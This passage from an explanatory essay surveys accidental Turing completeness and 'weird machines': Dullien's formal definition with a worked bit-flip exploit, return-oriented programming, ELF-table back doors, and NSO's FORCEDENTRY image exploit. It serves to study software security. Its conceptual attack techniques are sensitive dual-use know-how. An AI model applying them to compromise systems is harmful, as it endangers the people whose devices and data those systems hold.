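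A mathematical dispute from 2007 was much closer. Stephen Wolfram had offered $25,000 for a proof of whether a particular Turing machine with two states and three symbols was universal. Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, won the prize by proving that it was. But in Smith's construction, the tape starts with an endless pattern that never becomes repetitive. Rule 110 also needs an endless background, and it is considered only "weakly" universal even though that background repeats.

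Smith argued that the universality must come from the machine because the process that writes the starting pattern is not itself universal. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected on a mailing list for logicians that similar reasoning would show that a linear bounded automaton is universal. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine whose tape is limited to a length proportional to its input, and it is known not to be universal.

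The concern behind the objection is valid, because two devices that are not universal on their own can be universal together. For example, a machine is not universal if its only unlimited memory is one stack, a pile of symbols where it can reach only the top one. Adding a second stack makes it universal, because one stack can hold the tape to the left of a Turing machine's head and the other can hold the tape to the right. Similarly, an encoder that is not universal could supply something essential that the machine it is paired with lacks.

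Smith answered that somebody would have to keep restarting a linear bounded automaton by hand, with more tape each time. The starting pattern for Wolfram's machine contains a series of finite simulations, each able to run for more steps than the last, and the machine moves from one to the next without outside help. The discussion continued, and the journal *Complex Systems*, which Wolfram founded, published the proof in 2020. Smith's answer deals with the comparison, but the starting pattern is still unusual. The proof establishes universality under a definition that allows such patterns, but not under one that requires the tape to be blank outside the input. A similar question comes up with untrained language models, where the encoding is a codebook that a computer had to learn.

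### What does the computation cost?

A proof of Turing completeness can be correct even if the system is too slow for anyone to wait for the result. Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017) reports that the PowerPoint machine runs arbitrary code "albeit very slowly". In *Magic*, one step of the Turing machine normally takes eight turns. At a minute per turn, a million steps would take about 15 years, whereas a laptop can simulate them in a fraction of a second.

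Part of the trouble is that Turing machines are slow. A laptop can fetch any item from its memory almost directly, but a Turing machine has to move its head to the item one square at a time. Layering simulations also multiplies the delays. If a card game needs a thousand moves to imitate one step of some simple device, and the device needs a thousand steps to imitate one step of a Turing machine, each step of the Turing machine takes a million moves.

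A poor encoding can be far worse. If a system stores numbers as runs of identical symbols, each extra binary digit doubles the possible length of the run, so a 30-digit binary number can take up a billion symbols. That slowdown is exponential, but even a polynomial one can make a simulation impractical. If a simulation needs the square of the original number of steps, a computation of a billion steps becomes one of a billion billion, which takes about 32 years at a billion steps per second.

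A large constant slowdown can make a program useless. The processor instruction *mov*, which just copies data, can do the work of all the others. A reader noted in a 2020 discussion of *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* that a version of the 1993 video game *Doom* built with *mov* draws about one frame every seven hours. It is equivalent in theory to the original game, but the original ran at up to 35 frames per second, so the *mov* version is up to 880,000 times slower.

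Slowness offers little reassurance, however. The running time of a published construction is only an upper limit on the time the system needs, because its author usually wanted the simplest proof and not the fastest program. Rebane says that code written directly in CSS runs much faster than the same work done through an emulated 8086. Rule 110 looked exponentially slow until Neary and Woods found a faster construction. Many useful computations are also short enough to be practical on a very slow computer. Comparing two passwords, for example, takes a few dozen steps.

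A system can waste enormous amounts of time or memory without being Turing-complete. Dhall, a language for configuration files, guarantees that every program finishes, but another reader in the same discussion pointed out that a short Dhall program could still run for longer than the sun will last. A small ZIP file can expand until it fills a disk, although the format has no loops for an attacker to program. Conversely, an operator can run programs in a Turing-complete language and stop any that exceed a strict time limit.

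### What can the result touch?

A game of *Magic* can carry out any computation, but it can't open a file, because its tokens and spells change only the state of the game. Similarly, a text editor's "replace all" command can run programs if the user presses it repeatedly, but the output is still only text in the editor.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* treats Turing completeness with more concern, describing it as an escape hatch from a small, controllable system to one that "could do anything". In the 2020 discussion, a reader objected that being able to compute anything doesn't give a program access to the internet or the disk, or necessarily even to more memory. A researcher who wrote one of the weird-machine papers cited in the catalogue agreed that "Turing-complete" doesn't imply "insecure". In this researcher's view, people confuse computing a function with pushing a program into states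 that it should never be able to reach.

The objection is correct but incomplete. JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, is Turing-complete by design, and browsers can run scripts written by strangers fairly safely because they restrict which files and websites a script can reach. Designers can also give a system more access without making it any better at computing. A failed draft of the SVG image format would have let pictures open network connections, which would have been alarming even if SVG could not add two numbers.

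But few programs have as little access as a card game. Another participant pointed out that the program around an accidental computer often already holds sensitive data and has an internet connection, so code running inside it may need no further access. Someone replied that running inside a program is different from controlling it. That is true, and gaining control usually requires a fault in the program. Hidden code can still leak information through indirect effects, however. If it can alter the timing of its host's messages, an outsider may be able to read data from the delays.

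*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* also makes a better argument than the one about escape hatches. Many security flaws are hard to exploit blindly, but an attacker who can insert a program can have it work out what to do and succeed every time. On this view, computation makes an attacker's existing access much more useful, though it doesn't create access.

### Expressive power, programmability and authority

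A proof of Turing completeness concerns only a system's expressive power, which is the set of computations it can carry out under some encoding, however slow or hard to find. The proof leaves out two separate properties. Programmability is how easily someone can find the input that makes the system carry out a wanted computation, and authority is what the system can reach outside itself.

| System | Expressive power | Programmability | Authority |
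|---|---|---|---|
| *Magic* | any computation, in a game without limits on tokens or time | players arrange cards by hand from published instructions | the state of the game |
| PowerPoint machine | small Turing machines | the user fills in a punch card | shapes on a slide |
| Rebane's processor | most 8086 programs that fit in its memory | the user writes C and runs two scripts | mainly what the page displays |
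| JavaScript in a browser | any computation, if memory is unlimited | the user writes an ordinary program | the page, and whatever else the browser permits |

The properties can vary independently. Cherlin's machine and Rebane's both run in CSS, but a user of Cherlin's has to encode a Turing machine's rules in a stylesheet, while a user of Rebane's can write C and compile it. A switch that shuts down a power station has great authority but almost no expressive power. Its single effect can be disastrous, but designers know what it is and can put a lock on the switch.

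An unplanned capability matters in practice only when expressive power, programmability and authority are all present to some degree. Without expressive power, no input will produce the computation. Without programmability, a suitable input exists but nobody can find it. Without authority, someone can find and run the input, but it has no effect outside the system. A ZIP file that fills a disk shows that a little of each can be enough. The format can do little more than repeat data, but such files are easy to make, and the program that unpacks them is allowed to write to the disk.

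Limited programmability is the least dependable of the three safeguards, because programmability can increase while the system stays the same. Rule 110's table hasn't changed since the 1980s, but anyone can now follow Cook's instructions to turn a Turing machine into a starting row. The person who finds the input doesn't have to understand the system either. A testing tool trapped the document formatter roff in an endless loop by automatically trying huge numbers of inputs. Expressive power is hard even for experts to measure, as the years of work on Langton's ant and *Magic* show. Authority is usually easier to control, because a builder can withhold access to a file or a network.

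## The definition of a weird machine

A game of *Magic* can carry out any computation within the game's rules. People who attack software may need only a few steps of computation, but those steps usually have to put the program in a state its developer meant to rule out. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, coined the term "weird machine" for what these attackers program.

### From hacker slang to constructive proof

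Bratus first used the term "weird machine" in an invited talk in 2009, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a web page about the idea. The talk described advanced attacks as finding a hidden machine inside a program and programming it with specially prepared input. In slides from a repeat of the talk, *What hacker research taught me* (2010), Bratus wrote that a complex system contains "one intended machine, endless weird machines".

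The main example in the slides is an attack that uses no outside code. When a program finishes a subtask, it looks up in memory where to continue. An attacker who can overwrite that entry can send the program to another fragment of its own code, and can chain many fragments together with a series of false entries. Defences that look for foreign code don't detect this, because every instruction that runs was already part of the trusted program. Attackers had been developing the idea since 1997, about a decade before academic researchers named it return-oriented programming.

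*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) built on the slang to argue that a working exploit is a constructive proof that a program contains a computer nobody meant to put there. A constructive proof shows that something exists by producing an example of it. Exploit writers look for ways input can disturb the program's internal state, reduce these to small, dependable effects called "weird instructions", and combine the instructions into a program. Other practitioners check the proof by running the exploit. They often value the instructions more than the attack, which comes "almost as a natural afterthought".

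One successful exploit disproves the claim that a component does only what it was specified to do. Bratus and colleagues therefore see exploits as the mirror image of proofs that software is correct.

The claim can also stop being true without anyone noticing. When email was text-only, people spread a hoax that just reading a certain message would harm their computers. Experts laughed because plain text couldn't do that. Within a few years, email programs could display web pages and run code inside messages, and experts were telling people not to open mail from strangers.

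The 2011 article still lacked a precise definition. It located the weird machine in a set of program states that "explodes" in size when there is a bug. It took this idea from the security researcher Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, who had presented it earlier that year in *Exploitation and state machines*. But without a rule for which states belong to that set, two people could disagree about whether an attack used a weird machine.

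### Sane, transitory and weird states

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) supplied the definition. It starts from the premise that saying what a bug is requires saying what the software would be like without it. Dullien calls this bug-free ideal the intended machine, a finite-state machine that can also produce output. Real computers have finite memory, so a large enough finite-state machine can describe any real piece of software. The developer has only a general-purpose computer, not the intended machine itself, so Dullien treats all software as an emulator that makes the computer imitate the intended machine.

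Dullien's running example is a small server that keeps secrets. Each message to it contains a password and a secret, both 32-bit numbers. If the password is new, the server stores the pair, up to a limit of 5,000. If the password is already in memory, the server prints the secret stored with it and deletes the pair. If either number is zero, or a new pair arrives when the memory is full, the server prints 0. The intended machine has one state for every possible collection of stored pairs, and it starts in the state with no pairs.

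Two maps connect this ideal to the real computer. The instantiation map takes each intended state to the set of all real states that can represent it. For example, if the server holds one pair and its program keeps pairs in a row of 5,000 slots, the pair could be in any slot, so many real states represent the same intended state. The abstraction map goes the other way, from a real state to the intended state it represents. This map is partial, meaning it is undefined for many real states. If the same password appears in two slots with different secrets, the memory represents no intended state, because the intended machine never stores a password twice.

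A real state is sane if the abstraction map is defined for it. A transitory state is one where the map is undefined but which is a normal stage in an intended step. Whatever input arrives, it always leads to the sane state at the end of that step before the program prints anything. For instance, when the server stores a pair, it writes the password first and the secret a moment later, so the memory briefly contains half a pair. Any state that is neither sane nor transitory is weird.

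Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states. A hardware fault that flips a bit in memory can also cause one, as can a damaged disk that corrupts the program. The definition applies regardless of the cause, because it depends only on which state the computer reaches.

### Input as a program

A program usually can't detect that it has entered a weird state. It keeps running the code its developer wrote for sane states, which generally turns one weird state into another. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the emulated steps of the intended machine operate on weird states. Formally, it has the same seven parts as the intended machine.

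| Part | Intended machine, with the server as example | Weird machine |
|---|---|---|
| States | every allowed collection of stored pairs | the weird states |
| Starting state | no stored pairs | the first weird state the attacker reaches |
| Final states | none, since the server runs forever | all sane and transitory states |
| Possible inputs | pairs of 32-bit numbers | possibly different |
| Possible outputs | 32-bit numbers | possibly different |
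| Rule for the next state | store, delete or leave unchanged | whatever the same code does to a weird state |
| Rule for the output | print a secret or 0 | whatever the same code prints |

The sane and transitory states are final because the weird machine stops existing when the program reaches one of them. The program then emulates the intended machine again.

Dullien then describes two mathematically equivalent views of this arrangement. For the developer, the code and the contents of memory are the program, and the input is data. An attacker, who controls only the input, can regard the input as the program and the contents of memory as the data. Each message is then an instruction, and the server's code determines what it does. As long as the server stays in sane states, these instructions are harmless because they can only store and collect secrets. In a weird state, the same messages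 may have effects that nobody planned.

Nobody designed this instruction set, so it is awkward to use, and an attacker has to work out what each instruction does by studying the program. Nobody knows in advance how many weird states an attacker can reach or how much the machine can compute. Experts have repeatedly dismissed flaws as harmless that someone later exploited. According to Dullien, this happened with flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server, and with random bit flips caused by faulty memory hardware.

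Dullien defines exploitation as a process with three stages. The attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state (setup), moves it from there into a weird state (instantiation), and then sends input that makes the weird machine violate a security property of the intended machine (programming). An exploit is a weird-machine program that violates such a property. The definition excludes weird-machine programs that merely crash or print nonsense, unless doing so violates a security property.

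### How one flipped bit reveals a secret

The server's security property is that nobody can do better than guessing. Dullien states this as a game in which an attacker sends some messages, a defender stores a randomly chosen password and secret, and the attacker sends more messages. If the attacker sends *n* messages in total, the chance that the server prints the defender's secret must be at most *n*/2³². For 1,000 messages, that limit is about one in 4.3 million.

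Dullien then lets the attacker corrupt the server's memory once. After the defender has stored the secret, the attacker may pause the server at any moment, flip any one bit in its memory, and let it continue. The attacker cannot change the registers, the seven cells that hold the values the program is currently working with. Few real attackers have this much control, but a program that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

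Dullien describes two programs for the server. One uses linked lists, a common way to avoid searching the whole memory. Each record takes up three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and a pointer, which is the address of the next record. The pointers link the records in use into one list and the free records into another.

The attacker first stores and collects a few pairs to arrange the memory so that one of the attacker's records, A, points to another, B, which lies just before the defender's record. This is ordinary use and leaves the server in a sane state. B begins at cell 6, so A's pointer contains 6. The attacker then flips the pointer's last bit, which changes 6 to 7 (110 to 111 in binary). When the server follows the pointer, it starts reading one cell too late.

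| Cell | What it contains | What the server takes it for when it follows A's pointer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | B's password | nothing, since it skips this cell |
| 7 | B's secret | a password |
| 8 | B's pointer | a secret |
| 9 | the defender's password | a pointer |

B's secret acts as the false record's password, and the attacker chose that secret, so the attacker can send it to the server. The server prints B's pointer as if it were a secret, then deletes the false record. To delete a record, the server writes the address of the next free record, in this case 12, into the record's pointer cell. Here that cell holds the defender's password, so the password becomes 12. The attacker then sends 12, and the server prints the defender's secret.

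The program for the weird machine is two messages long, and it works every time. The server ran its own instructions in their proper order throughout, so defences that only check whether an attacker has diverted a program from its normal sequence of instructions would not have detected the attack.

### Why the flat array withstands the same attack

The other program uses a flat array of 5,000 slots, each with room for one pair. The server searches the slots in order and puts each new pair into the first empty one. To prove that this version is not exploitable, Dullien lists what a flipped bit can change, then shows how an ordinary attacker, who can't flip bits, could get the same output.

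| Effect of the flip | Resulting state | What an ordinary attacker can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| a stored password changes | sane | collect the secret and store it under the new password |
| a stored secret changes | sane | collect the secret and store the altered one |
| a password becomes 0, so its slot looks empty | sane | collect the secret |
| two passwords become identical | weird | use a third, unused password in place of the duplicate |
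| a stored secret becomes 0 | weird | send an invalid message, which also makes the server print 0 |

The first three substitutes require the attacker to know the password. An attacker who doesn't know it gains nothing from the flip, because the changed password is also unknown. In the two weird cases, the server prints nothing that an ordinary attacker couldn't have obtained, and it soon returns to a sane state.

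The substitutes sometimes take many extra messages. To store an altered pair in a particular slot, an ordinary attacker may first have to fill as many as 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs, then remove them afterwards. That takes up to 9,998 messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. An attacker who sends *n* messages and flips a bit therefore does no better than an ordinary attacker who sends *n* + 10,000.

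Dullien concludes that the flip can't double the attacker's chances, but the argument supports this only for attacks of at least 10,000 messages. For an attack of 100 messages, the argument shows only that the chance of success is at most about one in 425,000, compared with one in 43 million without a flip. The flip probably helps much less than this limit allows, since the extra messages are filler and not guesses.

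In the proof, Dullien also assumes that the program is secure when nobody flips a bit, and leaves readers to check the list of possible changes against the code. The registers must be protected, because one of them holds the address of the pair that the server is reading. If an attacker could flip a bit of that address just after the server had accepted the attacker's own password, the server could print someone else's secret.

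The security property covers only secrecy, so an attacker who flips a bit may still destroy or alter the defender's secret. Also, when a user collects a secret, the published code sets the password to 0 but leaves the secret in its slot. One flipped bit in the empty password cell would make that secret available again under a password the attacker knows. This doesn't affect the game, in which the defender never collects the secret, but it could matter in ordinary use. An earlier version of the example, in Dullien's *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), empties both cells, which prevents the problem.

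The two programs imitate the same intended machine and face the same attacker, but they differ in whether the server uses the contents of memory to determine where to read and write next. In the flat array, the server works out each address by counting in its protected registers, so a damaged cell is only a wrong password or a wrong secret and has no effect on other cells. In the linked list, some cells contain addresses, so by damaging one cell the attacker can make the server misread three others and overwrite one of them, in a place the attacker chooses.

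The safer design is slower because the server must search the slots one by one. Dullien suspects that a linked list anywhere in the affected memory may be enough for "anything can happen", if the attacker can make the program add and remove records. This conjecture rests on one small example, but many real programs manage memory with linked lists. Bratus and colleagues describe attacks on a widely used memory manager in which a damaged pointer likewise makes the program's own record-keeping write to an address the attacker chose.

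Dullien also distinguishes non-exploitable programs from provably correct ones. A proof of correctness shows that the software will never enter a weird state on its own. A program is non-exploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads harmlessly back to a sane one. A linked-list server could be provably correct and still leak secrets after a hardware fault.

### The difference from accidental Turing completeness

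Accidental Turing completeness differs from a weird machine in that it involves no malfunction. A weird machine exists only after a program has left its sane states, but when a spreadsheet runs Rule 110, every formula works as documented and the program stays in those states.

A weird machine also needn't be Turing-complete. After some bit flips, the flat-array server's weird machine can only print a single 0 before normal service resumes. The linked-list server leaks its secret after two instructions, without loops or unlimited storage. Conversely, a Turing-complete system may have no weird states that an attacker can reach. Dullien points out that it is easy to specify an intended machine that simulates a Turing-complete device and violates no security property.

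Researchers have often mixed up the two ideas. Papers on return-oriented programming commonly measured an attack's power by showing that the borrowed fragments of code were Turing-complete. Dullien objected in a blog post, *Turing completeness, weird machines, Twitter, and muddled terminology* (2018), that exploitation depends far more on which states an attacker can reach than on what the attacker can compute. According to the post, attackers really want whole-number arithmetic and the ability to read and write any part of memory. The arithmetic is expressive power, but the memory access is authority.

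A system can belong to both categories. The bug in *Pokémon Yellow* puts the game into a weird state, where the player's actions serve as instructions for writing any program the console can run. Many attackers similarly use the weird machine just long enough to take control of the processor, which is much easier to program because its manufacturer documents what every instruction does.

The same blog post criticizes how people had started to use "weird machine" for any surprising computation in something that was working as designed. But Bratus also uses the term broadly. The abstract of a talk called *Adventures with weird machines thirty years after "Reflections on Trusting Trust"* applies it to tables of data in program files and processors that turn out to be as powerful as code, and says the talk will discuss what they mean "beyond bugs". *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in the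 magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes a programmer's error as only one of many ways to reach the same unplanned machine.

The broad usage highlights that attackers get most of their power from features that work exactly as designed, which Dullien's definition can obscure. However, it also groups together problems that need different remedies. If a program has entered a weird state, someone can repair the fault that let it in, but if the program was obeying its own rules, the only remedies are to change the rules or to limit what the program can affect.

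The narrow definition works only when somebody can say what the intended machine is. Dullien acknowledges that developers often work from a specification that is very incomplete or doesn't exist. If nobody decided whether a document may contain a loop, there is no way to tell whether a looping document has put the program reading it into a weird state. The problem is worse for a trained neural network, whose internal states nobody designed.

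### Weird machines as insecure compilation

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using the program's own source code as the specification. Programmers write in a source language, and a compiler translates their code into a target language that the computer can run. The programmer thinks in terms of the source language, but the attacker interacts with the translated program, which may allow things that the source language can't express.

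Suppose a program asks for a user's number and looks up that person's record in a database. In the source language, the input has to be a number, so the program can only return one person's data. The compiled version accepts any text as input and inserts it into the database query. An attacker can type a fragment of the query language that makes the search condition true for every record, and the program returns the whole table.

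Paykin and colleagues define a context as everything that surrounds a program and interacts with it, including its input. An exploit is a context in the target language that makes the compiled program behave in a way that no context in the source language could cause. In symbols, let *V* be the vulnerable program, *V*↓ its compiled form, and *B* the behaviour of a program together with its context. An attack *A* is an exploit if there is no source context *C* for which *B*(*C*[*V*]) corresponds to *B*(*A*[*V*↓]). The weird machine of *V* is the set of all behaviours that exploits can produce. Building on earlier work, they show that a compiler leaves no exploits exactly when every property that holds for a source program in all contexts also holds for its compiled version.

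This definition compares behaviour, whereas Dullien's compares states, so some cases meet one definition but not the other. If a flipped bit changes a stored secret in the flat-array server, the computer moves from one sane state to another by a transition that the intended machine doesn't have. Dullien's definition of exploitation requires a weird state, so it doesn't cover such transitions, although the proof for the flat array deals with them separately. Paykin and colleagues do count such a transition if it produces behaviour that the source program could not.

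The two definitions also disagree in the opposite direction. Some C programs read two neighbouring 32-bit numbers as if they were one 64-bit number. C does not define what this means, so it is weird under Dullien's approach. But a legitimate C program could have computed the same result by other means, so it is not an exploit under the newer definition. Paykin and colleagues settled on this answer "after some debate", and allow that some readers may disagree.

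The newer definition gives odd results in other cases. In one example, a program contains a fixed password, and an overlong input makes it print that password. The definition does not count this as an exploit, because someone could have written a source program that prints the same word. A stricter variant does count it, but also counts the harmless trick with the 64-bit number. On the other hand, if the source language guarantees unlimited memory, making the compiled program run out of memory counts as an exploit.

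The two approaches also treat timing differently. Suppose a password checker compares letters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. In the source language, an attacker learns only whether a guess was right, so finding an unknown password of eight lower-case letters could take about 209 billion guesses. In the compiled version, the attacker can also measure how long each answer takes. A guess with more correct letters at the beginning takes longer to reject, so the attacker can find the letters one by one in at most 208 guesses, 26 for each letter. Paykin and colleagues count this as an exploit. *Turing completeness, weird machines, Twitter, and muddled terminology* recommends weird machines as the framework for nearly all exploits, but makes an exception for attacks based on such indirect signals.

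One example in Paykin and colleagues' paper shows how little computation a weird machine requires. The source program prints a number *x*, and the source language has only zero and positive numbers. The target language also has negative numbers, so an attacker can supply one and the compiled program will print it, but this weird machine can do nothing else.

Checking the number first and printing nothing if it is negative removes the original weird machine but creates another, because the source program always prints something. Printing 0 instead leaves no weird machine, because the repaired program can then produce only outputs that the source program could have produced.

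## Weird machines found in document formats, program files and processors

Dullien's secret-keeping server is a toy example, but researchers and attackers have found unplanned computers in widely used phones, operating systems and processors. Only some of these meet Dullien's definition of a weird machine, while the rest fit Bratus's broader one.

### Return-oriented programming

An attacker who can use a bug to redirect a program's execution still has to make the program do something useful. For years, the usual method was to include machine code in the input and make the program run it. Defenders responded with a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), which lets a program write to a piece of memory or run instructions from it, but not both. By 2007, OpenBSD, Windows and a set of Linux patches all enforced some version of the rule, and Intel and AMD processors had built-in support for it.

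Attackers could still divert a program into the C library, a collection of standard routines that nearly every Unix program loads. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that such an attack can include branches and can work without the library's most dangerous routines. Defenders had thought the attack was much weaker, because they believed it could only call one routine after another and that the library's maintainers could limit it further by removing those dangerous routines.

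Shacham's method, return-oriented programming, is the fragment-chaining attack from Bratus's slides, and it calls no routines. Each fragment is two or three instructions ending in a "return", which makes the processor take its next address from the stack, an area of memory where a program stores information about unfinished subtasks. The attacker's list of addresses is the program, and each fragment acts as one of its instructions. Shacham found fragments for moving data, doing arithmetic, branching and making requests to the operating system.

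Many of these fragments were in the library by accident. Instructions for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, vary in length and follow one another without separators. Shacham compares them to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts at the wrong letter can find "dress" in "address" and "head" in "the address". In one example, a processor that starts reading one byte late decodes two instructions from an encryption routine as four different ones, ending in a return. A search program that worked backwards from every possible return found thousands of usable sequences in one version of the library.

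The attack also works on processors other than x86. Shacham and others later made it work on SPARC, which, like MIPS, has fixed-length instructions and so contains no hidden ones. They argued in *Return-Oriented Programming* that the threat is general. With enough code to choose from, the fragments that programmers and compilers put there on purpose are sufficient.

W⊕X still keeps foreign code from running, as its designers promised. They wrongly assumed that an attacker without foreign code could not choose what the computer does. Other researchers later compiled a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, into a chain of code fragments from the Windows kernel.

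### Tables that run before the program does

A Linux program file, in a format called ELF, contains machine code and a set of tables. The code can't run straight away because it refers to library routines whose addresses are unknown until they are in memory. A program called the loader uses the tables to fill in these addresses. Each "relocation entry" specifies a value for the loader to compute and where to write it, and each "symbol entry" records the name and value of something the program uses.

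Shapiro, Bratus and Smith (2013), in *"Weird Machines" in ELF*, turned these tables into a programming language. Relocation entries serve as instructions and symbol entries as registers. For example, if a symbol has the value 1 and a relocation entry adds 2, the loader writes 3 to the chosen address. A second type of relocation entry copies data, and a third writes a fixed number. These three types, out of the 13 that the standard Linux tools used, were enough for a compiler called Cobbler, which translates programs from Brainfuck, a minimal Turing-complete language, into ELF tables. Cobbler supports every Brainfuck command except those for input and output.

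Loops were the difficult part, because the loader normally processes the entries once, in order. Cobbler's entries overwrite the loader's record of which table it is reading and where that table ends, so the loader goes back and processes some entries again. Each entry is well-formed and does what the documentation describes, but the loader's developers probably never expected an entry to change that record. Nobody wrote the specification needed to decide whether the loader has entered a weird state, a gap that Dullien acknowledged.

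As a demonstration, Shapiro and colleagues hid a back door in *ping*, a small program that tests network connections. The program starts with administrator rights and normally gives them up almost at once. The researchers added nine relocation entries and one symbol entry, which made it keep those rights and use them to start any program the user named. They did not change its machine code, and it still tested connections as usual.

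The back door needed no loops or branches, so it used only a small part of the loader's expressive power. Shapiro and colleagues, like Dullien, warn against treating Turing completeness as a measure of danger, since a finite-state machine that gives an attacker full control is just as dangerous as a Turing-complete one. They give an even simpler example for Apple computers, whose program files store the names of library routines as text. Changing one letter to turn "setuid" into "getuid" could stop a program from giving up its administrator rights. The edit performs no computation and works because the loader controls which routine a program calls.

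These results undermined security tools that treated the tables as safe. Many virus scanners looked for known pieces of code, and one scheme for signing program files did not cover the tables the loader uses to locate everything. The practical danger was limited because an attacker must be able to alter the program file. Someone who can do that can usually change the code as well, so the main benefit of using the tables is concealment. Cobbler also worked only on programs that load at a fixed address, as most did by default at the time.

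ELF tables are one of several examples. *What are Weird Machines?* lists similar work on the data that programs use to recover from errors and on the records that Unix restores after interrupting a program.

### Computing without completing an instruction

When a computation runs in the loader, the processor still executes the loader's own instructions. In *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, Bangert, Bratus and colleagues (2013) built a computer on an x86 processor that runs without the processor ever completing an instruction.

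Whenever a program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in tables the operating system has filled in. If it finds no valid entry, it raises a page fault. It saves its current state in memory, loads a different state, and jumps to a routine meant to handle the fault. Bangert and colleagues gave this routine an invalid address too, so trying to fetch its first instruction causes another page fault, and the processor goes from fault to fault indefinitely.

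Each fault also makes the processor write an error code on the stack, which moves the stack pointer (the number that marks the top of the stack) down by one place. If the stack pointer holds a value from the computation, this subtracts 1 from it. If the value was already 0, the write fails and the processor raises a double fault. The two kinds of fault can lead to different tables, so the machine can branch.

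The result is a computer with one instruction. The instruction reads a number from a memory cell, subtracts 1, stores the result in another cell, and determines which instruction runs next according to whether the number was 0. The tables are the program, and ordinary pages of memory hold the numbers. Bangert and colleagues used this computer to run the Game of Life, with 31 of these instructions for each cell in each generation and normal code only to display the results.

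They call the machine Turing-complete, which is true only if the term is used loosely. Its numbers go up to only 1,023, and the cells each instruction uses are fixed in advance. A larger computation therefore needs more instructions as well as more memory, like the spreadsheet that needs a new row of formulas for every step.

Bangert and colleagues say that their machine is neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. Only software with the powers of an operating system can set up the tables, and the published version could write just four bytes in each page of memory. The processor also behaved as its manual describes, so by Dullien's definition it never entered a weird state. The machine disproved an assumption in security analysis that a record of the instructions a processor has completed captures everything it has computed. None of the emulators and tracing tools that Bangert and colleagues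 tried fully reproduced the behaviour their machine relied on.

### The computer inside a PDF image

In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, captured an attack used against a Saudi activist. The attack, FORCEDENTRY, came from NSO Group, which sells hacking tools to governments. It took over iPhones through Apple's iMessage without the victim tapping anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, analysed a sample and called it "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever seen".

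The attack used an iMessage feature that made GIF animations repeat endlessly. iMessage passed any file with a name ending in ".gif" to code that made a modified copy, but that code ignored the name and guessed the format from the contents. Strangers could therefore send a phone files in more than 20 image formats, some of them obscure, and the phone would process them before showing the message. NSO sent a PDF containing an image in a format called JBIG2.

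JBIG2 compresses black-and-white scans of documents and dates from the late 1990s, when storage was scarce. An office scanner might store one picture of the letter "e" and a list of the places where it appears on the page. The decoder, the program that turns the file back into a picture, then copies the "e" to each place.

Copies made this way are slightly wrong because no two scanned letters are identical, so the format can also store corrections. Suppose one row of pixels in the stored "e" is 0110, and the same row in a particular scanned "e" is 0111. The file can contain the mask 0001, which the decoder combines with the stored row using XOR, an operation that flips a pixel wherever the mask has a 1. The result is 0111, the same as the scanned row. Corrections can also use AND, OR or XNOR (the opposite of XOR), and can read pixels already on the page.

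These are the operations of a logic circuit. XOR with 1 flips a pixel, and an AND followed by a flip is NAND, which can be combined to make all the other gates. The usual circuit for adding two binary numbers needs five operations for each pair of digits, or 320 for 64-digit numbers. Someone could therefore write a valid JBIG2 file that adds numbers by drawing single pixels.

The JBIG2 format alone doesn't meet the strict definition of Turing completeness, although Beer and Groß call it Turing-complete in the heading above their account of this. A JBIG2 file is a list of drawing commands that the decoder goes through once. It works as a circuit of fixed size, so larger inputs require a longer file. A circuit drawn on a page would also be harmless, since it could only change the picture.

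The harm came from a mistake in the decoder. Before carrying out certain commands, the decoder adds up how many small images they refer to and stores the total in a 32-bit counter, which goes back to zero after about 4.3 billion. An attacker can make the total wrap around to a small number, so that the decoder reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

In FORCEDENTRY, this overflow replaced the height in the decoder's record of the page's dimensions with a very large number. The decoder checks each drawing command against that record, so it now accepted positions far outside the page. Commands for combining pixels could then read and change other data in the program's memory.

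| | What the JBIG2 format supplied | What the memory error added |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | drawing commands that apply AND, OR, XOR and XNOR | no new operations |
| Storage | the page and the small stored images | other parts of the program's memory |
| What the result could affect | the picture | the program's own data, and through it the program's behaviour |

The attackers needed both the format's ability to express computation and the memory access that the error gave them, because an iPhone places data at addresses that change from one run to the next. They had to search the memory and calculate addresses during the attack. In a similar attack on a web browser, a JavaScript program would do these calculations, but the image format has no scripting language. NSO's developers instead used over 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a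 circuit for comparing numbers. This computer ran the first steps of the next stage of the attack, an escape from the restricted process that handled the image.

Apple fixed the error in September 2021 and then stopped decoding GIFs in the exposed process. The phone's software still included the JBIG2 decoder at that point, although the format was no longer common. It had declined partly because some encoders occasionally swapped similar characters, which changed the numbers in scanned invoices.

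### JavaScript in PDF files

PDF files can also contain ordinary programs, because the format allows JavaScript. Hobbyists have used it to make PDFs that run *Tetris* and *Doom*. These games involve no accident or bug, although they look more impressive than an adder made of pixels. The developers of a PDF viewer know that it contains a script interpreter, so they can limit what scripts can access, let users turn scripts off, or leave the interpreter out.

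Beer and Groß recall that PDFs were a popular target around 2011, and that JavaScript made reliable attacks on them far easier to develop. Apple's PDF software seems to have left out the JavaScript interpreter. That removed the programming language everyone knew about, but an image format inside the PDF still supplied logic gates.

Not every attack through an image needs a weird machine. NSO later attacked iMessage again using WebP, another compressed image format. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) reports that the image made the decoder write one 32-bit value outside the memory reserved for a table, after which decoding failed. The analyst had first checked which of the format's features the image used, expecting to find a second weird machine, but that guess was "completely wrong".

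### From Spectre to weird gates

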